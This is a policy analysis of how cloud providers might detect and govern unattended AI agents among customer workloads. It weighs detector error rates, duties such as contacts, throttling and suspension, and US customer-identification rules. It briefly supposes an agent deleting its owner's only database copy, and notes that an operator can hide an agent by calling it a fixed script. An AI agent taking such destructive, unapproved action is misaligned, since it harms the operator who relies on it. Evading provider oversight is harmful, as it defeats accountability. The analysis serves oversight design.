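A provider could estimate the share of workloads that are unattended agents better by picking workloads at random and asking their operators than by counting the workloads its detector flags. In the first example, the detector flags 1.89 per cent of all workloads, almost twice the true share. With 10,000 honest answers from operators, a provider could estimate a share of 1 per cent to within about 0.2 percentage points.

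### What a wrong flag costs under each duty

With 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, a duty does more good than harm only if the benefit of applying it to a real agent is more than 10 per cent larger than the harm of applying it to an ordinary workload by mistake. At a precision of 90 per cent, the benefit can be as little as about a ninth of the harm.

A duty that imposes little burden could easily pass this test even if only 48 per cent of flagged workloads are agents. Suspension fails it even with a perfect detector, because most agents are harmless and stopping them benefits nobody. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 causes serious harm in a given month. Suspending every flagged workload would stop nine harmful agents, 8,991 harmless ones and 9,900 ordinary jobs. A perfect detector would stop all ten harmful agents, but also 9,990 harmless ones.

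The table sets out the costs of six duties, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Duty | Cost of a wrong flag to the customer | Cost of a miss to others | What the provider must inspect or keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Small, unless the record leaks or misleads an investigator | Harder to trace damage to an operator | Billing and connection data, which can reveal a customer's habits |
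| Ask the customer | A few minutes, repeated if the provider keeps asking | A forgotten agent stays forgotten | Connection data |
| Require a declaration | Time to find the answer, and a penalty if it is wrong | No false statement to hold against the operator later | Nothing to collect it, but code or settings to verify it |
| Require a reachable contact | Somebody's nights, or the price of an on-call service | Damage continues while the provider looks for someone | A telephone number and the results of test calls |
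| Throttle | Late backups and slow websites | An attack runs at full speed | Traffic volumes and destinations |
| Suspend | An outage, and possibly damaged data | Harm continues until somebody notices | Evidence of what the workload did, perhaps including its contents |

A provider can keep basic records for every customer, so this duty needs no label. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates record keeping as highly feasible with the data that providers already hold. Storing the detector's result as fact would be risky, because at 48 per cent precision more than half of the entries marked "runs an agent" would be false, and an investigator who read them two years later might not know that. It would be safer to store the evidence, such as the date of a connection to a model API, and delete it after a fixed period. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting access, so that most readers see only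 totals or records without names, and anyone who wants identifiable records has to show a compelling need.

Canale and Soulis designed their own tool to show the user a notice to acknowledge and never block the agent. They think blocking would push people towards less visible ways of using agents. They also warn that a notice interrupts a person who may have done nothing wrong, and that a detector that interrupted every build would lose users' trust within a day. If a question takes five minutes to answer, the 9,900 wrongly flagged customers lose a total of 825 hours. That seems acceptable if it happens once a year, but not if it happens every night.

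A contact who must answer at 02:00 costs far more. If an on-call service costs $50 a month, requiring one for 9,900 ordinary workloads flagged by mistake would cost their operators $495,000 a month. A provider can avoid most of this cost by asking operators first and basing the requirement on their answers instead of on the flag.

Throttling harms different jobs in different ways. A general limit on network traffic could delay job A's backup until the morning, when customers need the database, and could prolong the outage that job C is meant to repair. A limit on connections to unfamiliar machines would affect neither job. Chan and colleagues describe another option, in which the company that runs an agent pauses a risky activity until the user confirms it, as a bank does with a suspicious payment. A bank can hold one payment and let the others through, but a provider that rents out a virtual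 machine usually can't isolate one of the agent's actions, so it would have to block a whole class of connections or stop the machine.

### Proposals to use providers as intermediaries

Chan and colleagues propose that cloud providers look for large deployments of agents, which can multiply one user's impact and are easier to notice because they use a lot of computing power. If a provider can identify such a deployment, it may ask the customer for proof of certain "visibility measures". These can include identifiers that show other services they are dealing with an agent, monitoring while the agent runs, and logs of what it did.

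The proposal reaches only the fourth column of the table above, and only in part, because the customer supplies the proof and the provider does not have to read the agent's data. But it assumes the provider can already tell whether a large deployment consists of agents. It would also miss job C, whose small server does none of the model's computing. An operator could run thousands of such jobs under separate accounts without any one account looking large.

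Chan and colleagues warn of risks in their own idea. Because a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, monitoring those companies' users would amount to monitoring much of society. A provider could misuse what it learned, or attackers could steal it. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and perhaps having courts consider compliance when deciding who is liable for an accident. Under that arrangement, a wrongly flagged customer could ignore the request without losing service.

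*Governing Through the Cloud* gives providers a wider role. They would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules. To check a workload, the provider would verify the customer's identity, collect a declaration of what the hardware is for, compare the declaration with an automated classification, and investigate further where the classification is uncertain. The provider could respond to a violation by stopping one workload, reducing the customer's computing power, imposing a fine or closing the account.

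The paper reports that classifiers were 95 per cent accurate at telling ten types of AI model apart after training on data from more than 3,000 workloads that used AI chips. It warns that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Accuracy may also be lower on a commercial service, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few hardware configurations.

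Such errors are manageable in the paper's intended use because it involves few customers. The process applies to customers who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, which in 2024 meant tens of thousands of AI chips. If a provider has 100 such customers, a 5 per cent error rate means about five mistakes, and staff could telephone all five customers. The same rate applied to 990,000 ordinary workloads would mean 49,500 mistakes. A provider looking for agents cannot narrow the group by the amount of hardware rented, because an agent that calls a hosted model can run on the cheapest server available.

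### The American customer-identification rule

The United States came close to giving cloud providers a duty that depended on recognising one kind of workload. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule that the Commerce Department published on 29 January 2024, would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the providers would also have had to report transactions that might let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with "malicious cyber-enabled activity".

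Unlike the identity check, the reporting duty depended on the workload. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the definition could have covered all sufficiently large models, with the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical parameters later. According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, providers would have had to determine whether a customer might be training such a model.

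According to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, a provider would have had to report once it had "knowledge" of the training. The report would have named the customer and described the training run. Under a similar rule for agents, it would be unclear how good a detector must be before its flags count as knowledge. Flags that are wrong more often than right hardly seem enough, but flags that are right 90 per cent of the time might be. A provider could then reduce its reporting duties by choosing a worse detector, unless the rule also set a minimum standard for detection.

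Even the simpler identity check would have reduced privacy for people outside its target group. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a summary of the American digital-rights group's comments, points out that a provider can't identify its foreign customers without also asking American ones for proof of who they are. The provider would also have had to keep foreign customers' payment details, IP addresses and the time of every access for long periods. CDT also argued that the reports would have included subscriber information that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, forbids providers to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process. Having to check customers outside the target group would be a worse problem under a rule for agents, because no document identifies a program as an agent the way a passport shows a person's nationality.

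The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed, though the archive collected the text in March 2025 and warns that it may be out of date. The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. A White House notice of March 2026 records that an order of 20 January 2025 revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the AI-training reports depended. The same notice extends a national emergency for another year and still lists Executive Order 13984, the basis of the identity checks, among the measures taken under it. The department could therefore revive the identity checks more easily than the test for AI training.

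In November 2026, the same bureau issued a separate rule on remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect as an interim final rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give customers linked to China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

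This rule relies mainly on quantity and nationality, so applying it mostly doesn't require knowing what a customer's program does. The exception is commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content and need no licence. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), anyone who uses that exemption must report it to the bureau. Companies therefore have a reason to declare a recommender system, since doing so spares them the licence, whereas declaring an agent under a hosting rule would usually add to their obligations.

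### Combining declaration, questions and conduct

A provider could combine the three approaches so that each decision rests on evidence strong enough for it.

1. **Declaration.** Operators whose workloads use a language model state whether it chooses actions and whether a person must approve each one. If nobody has to approve them, the operator names a contact who can stop the agent at any hour.
2. **Questions.** If technical signals contradict the answer, or the operator has never given one, the provider asks. It imposes no other duty because of the signals.
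3. **Action on conduct.** The provider throttles or suspends a workload only for what it does, such as scanning strangers' machines, under rules that apply to every customer.

The label's main benefit is limiting an expensive duty to the workloads that need it. At $50 a month per workload, round-the-clock contacts would cost $500,000 a month for 10,000 agents and $50 million for all 1,000,000 workloads. A fair objection is that a provider might instead require contacts only from customers whose workloads can reach many outside machines, whatever software they run. That rule would avoid the label but include crawlers and miss some agents.

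When operators declare their agents, the remaining flags become less reliable, because fewer of the workloads that the provider still has to examine are agents. Suppose operators declare 8,000 of the 10,000 agents. The detector flags 1,800 of the other 2,000, along with the same 9,900 ordinary workloads, so only 15 per cent of the 11,700 flagged workloads are agents. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the figure is 65 per cent. Neither figure is a good reason to suspend anyone, but even 15 per cent may justify asking the operator a question that takes five minutes to answer.

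Suppose further that half of the 1,800 operators had overlooked their agents and now declare them, while the other half deny having any. The questions then add 900 agents to the 8,000 already declared. The provider also receives 10,800 denials, 900 of them false. If it demanded code from everyone who said no, it would read the code of 11 truthful customers for every liar it found. Under the combined scheme, it instead accepts the denials and keeps them as evidence in case a workload later causes damage.

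Customers who don't answer are harder to deal with. If one in five of the 9,900 wrongly flagged customers ignored the question and the provider suspended everyone who didn't reply, it would cut off 1,980 ordinary workloads based only on a signal, which the scheme is supposed to prevent. But if silence had no consequences, anyone hiding an agent would stay silent. The provider could instead limit how many unfamiliar machines the workload may contact until the customer replies. This mild throttling departs slightly from the principle of acting only on conduct, but most ordinary jobs would never reach the limit.

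Declaration can also help once harmful conduct begins, because it gives the provider someone to call. If that contact says a port scan is an authorised test, the provider should ask to see the target owner's permission, since OpenAI's staff also had an explanation for the scan they allowed to continue in June.

### The four jobs under the combined scheme

The table assumes that each operator answers honestly.

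| Job | Declaration | Would signals prompt a question? | Duty before anything goes wrong | If it scans strangers' machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: backup | None, because it uses no model | No | None | Throttle or suspend |
| B: fixed summary | The model chooses no actions | Only if it seems to act on replies | None | Throttle or suspend |
| C: unattended repair | The model chooses actions and nobody approves them | No | A contact who can stop it at any hour | Call the contact, and throttle or suspend |
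| D: repair with approval | The model chooses actions and an engineer approves them | No | Report any change to the approval setting | Call the engineer if she has given a number, and throttle or suspend |

Job B is the job the provider is most likely to ask about unnecessarily. If the job sends its email through a shell, a detector that can monitor activity inside the machine may mistake it for an agent. After the operator answers that the steps are fixed, the provider need not ask again unless the signals change.

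If job C's operator has forgotten to declare it, the question serves as a reminder. An operator who wants to hide job C can call it a fixed script, and the provider will probably accept that answer, because an ordinary program could produce the same signals. The scheme then gives the provider no further reason to act unless job C harms somebody else.

The provider can't tell job D from job C, so it relies entirely on the operator's word to identify job D. If the engineer switches off the approval prompt and forgets to report it, the provider has an out-of-date answer and no number to call at night. Requiring a contact for job D as well would be simpler. The engineer is already awake to approve commands whenever job D needs her, so the requirement would add little work for her, and the provider would no longer need to know whether she was approving them.

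None of this would stop job C from deleting its owner's only copy of a database, which breaks no conduct rule. But a provider could offer every operator who declares an agent a free nightly copy of the server's disk, kept where the agent cannot delete it. The copy would limit the loss without the provider inspecting the agent's activity, and it would give honest operators a reason to declare. The provider would have to store another copy of the customer's data, which creates a privacy risk, so the operator should be able to refuse it.
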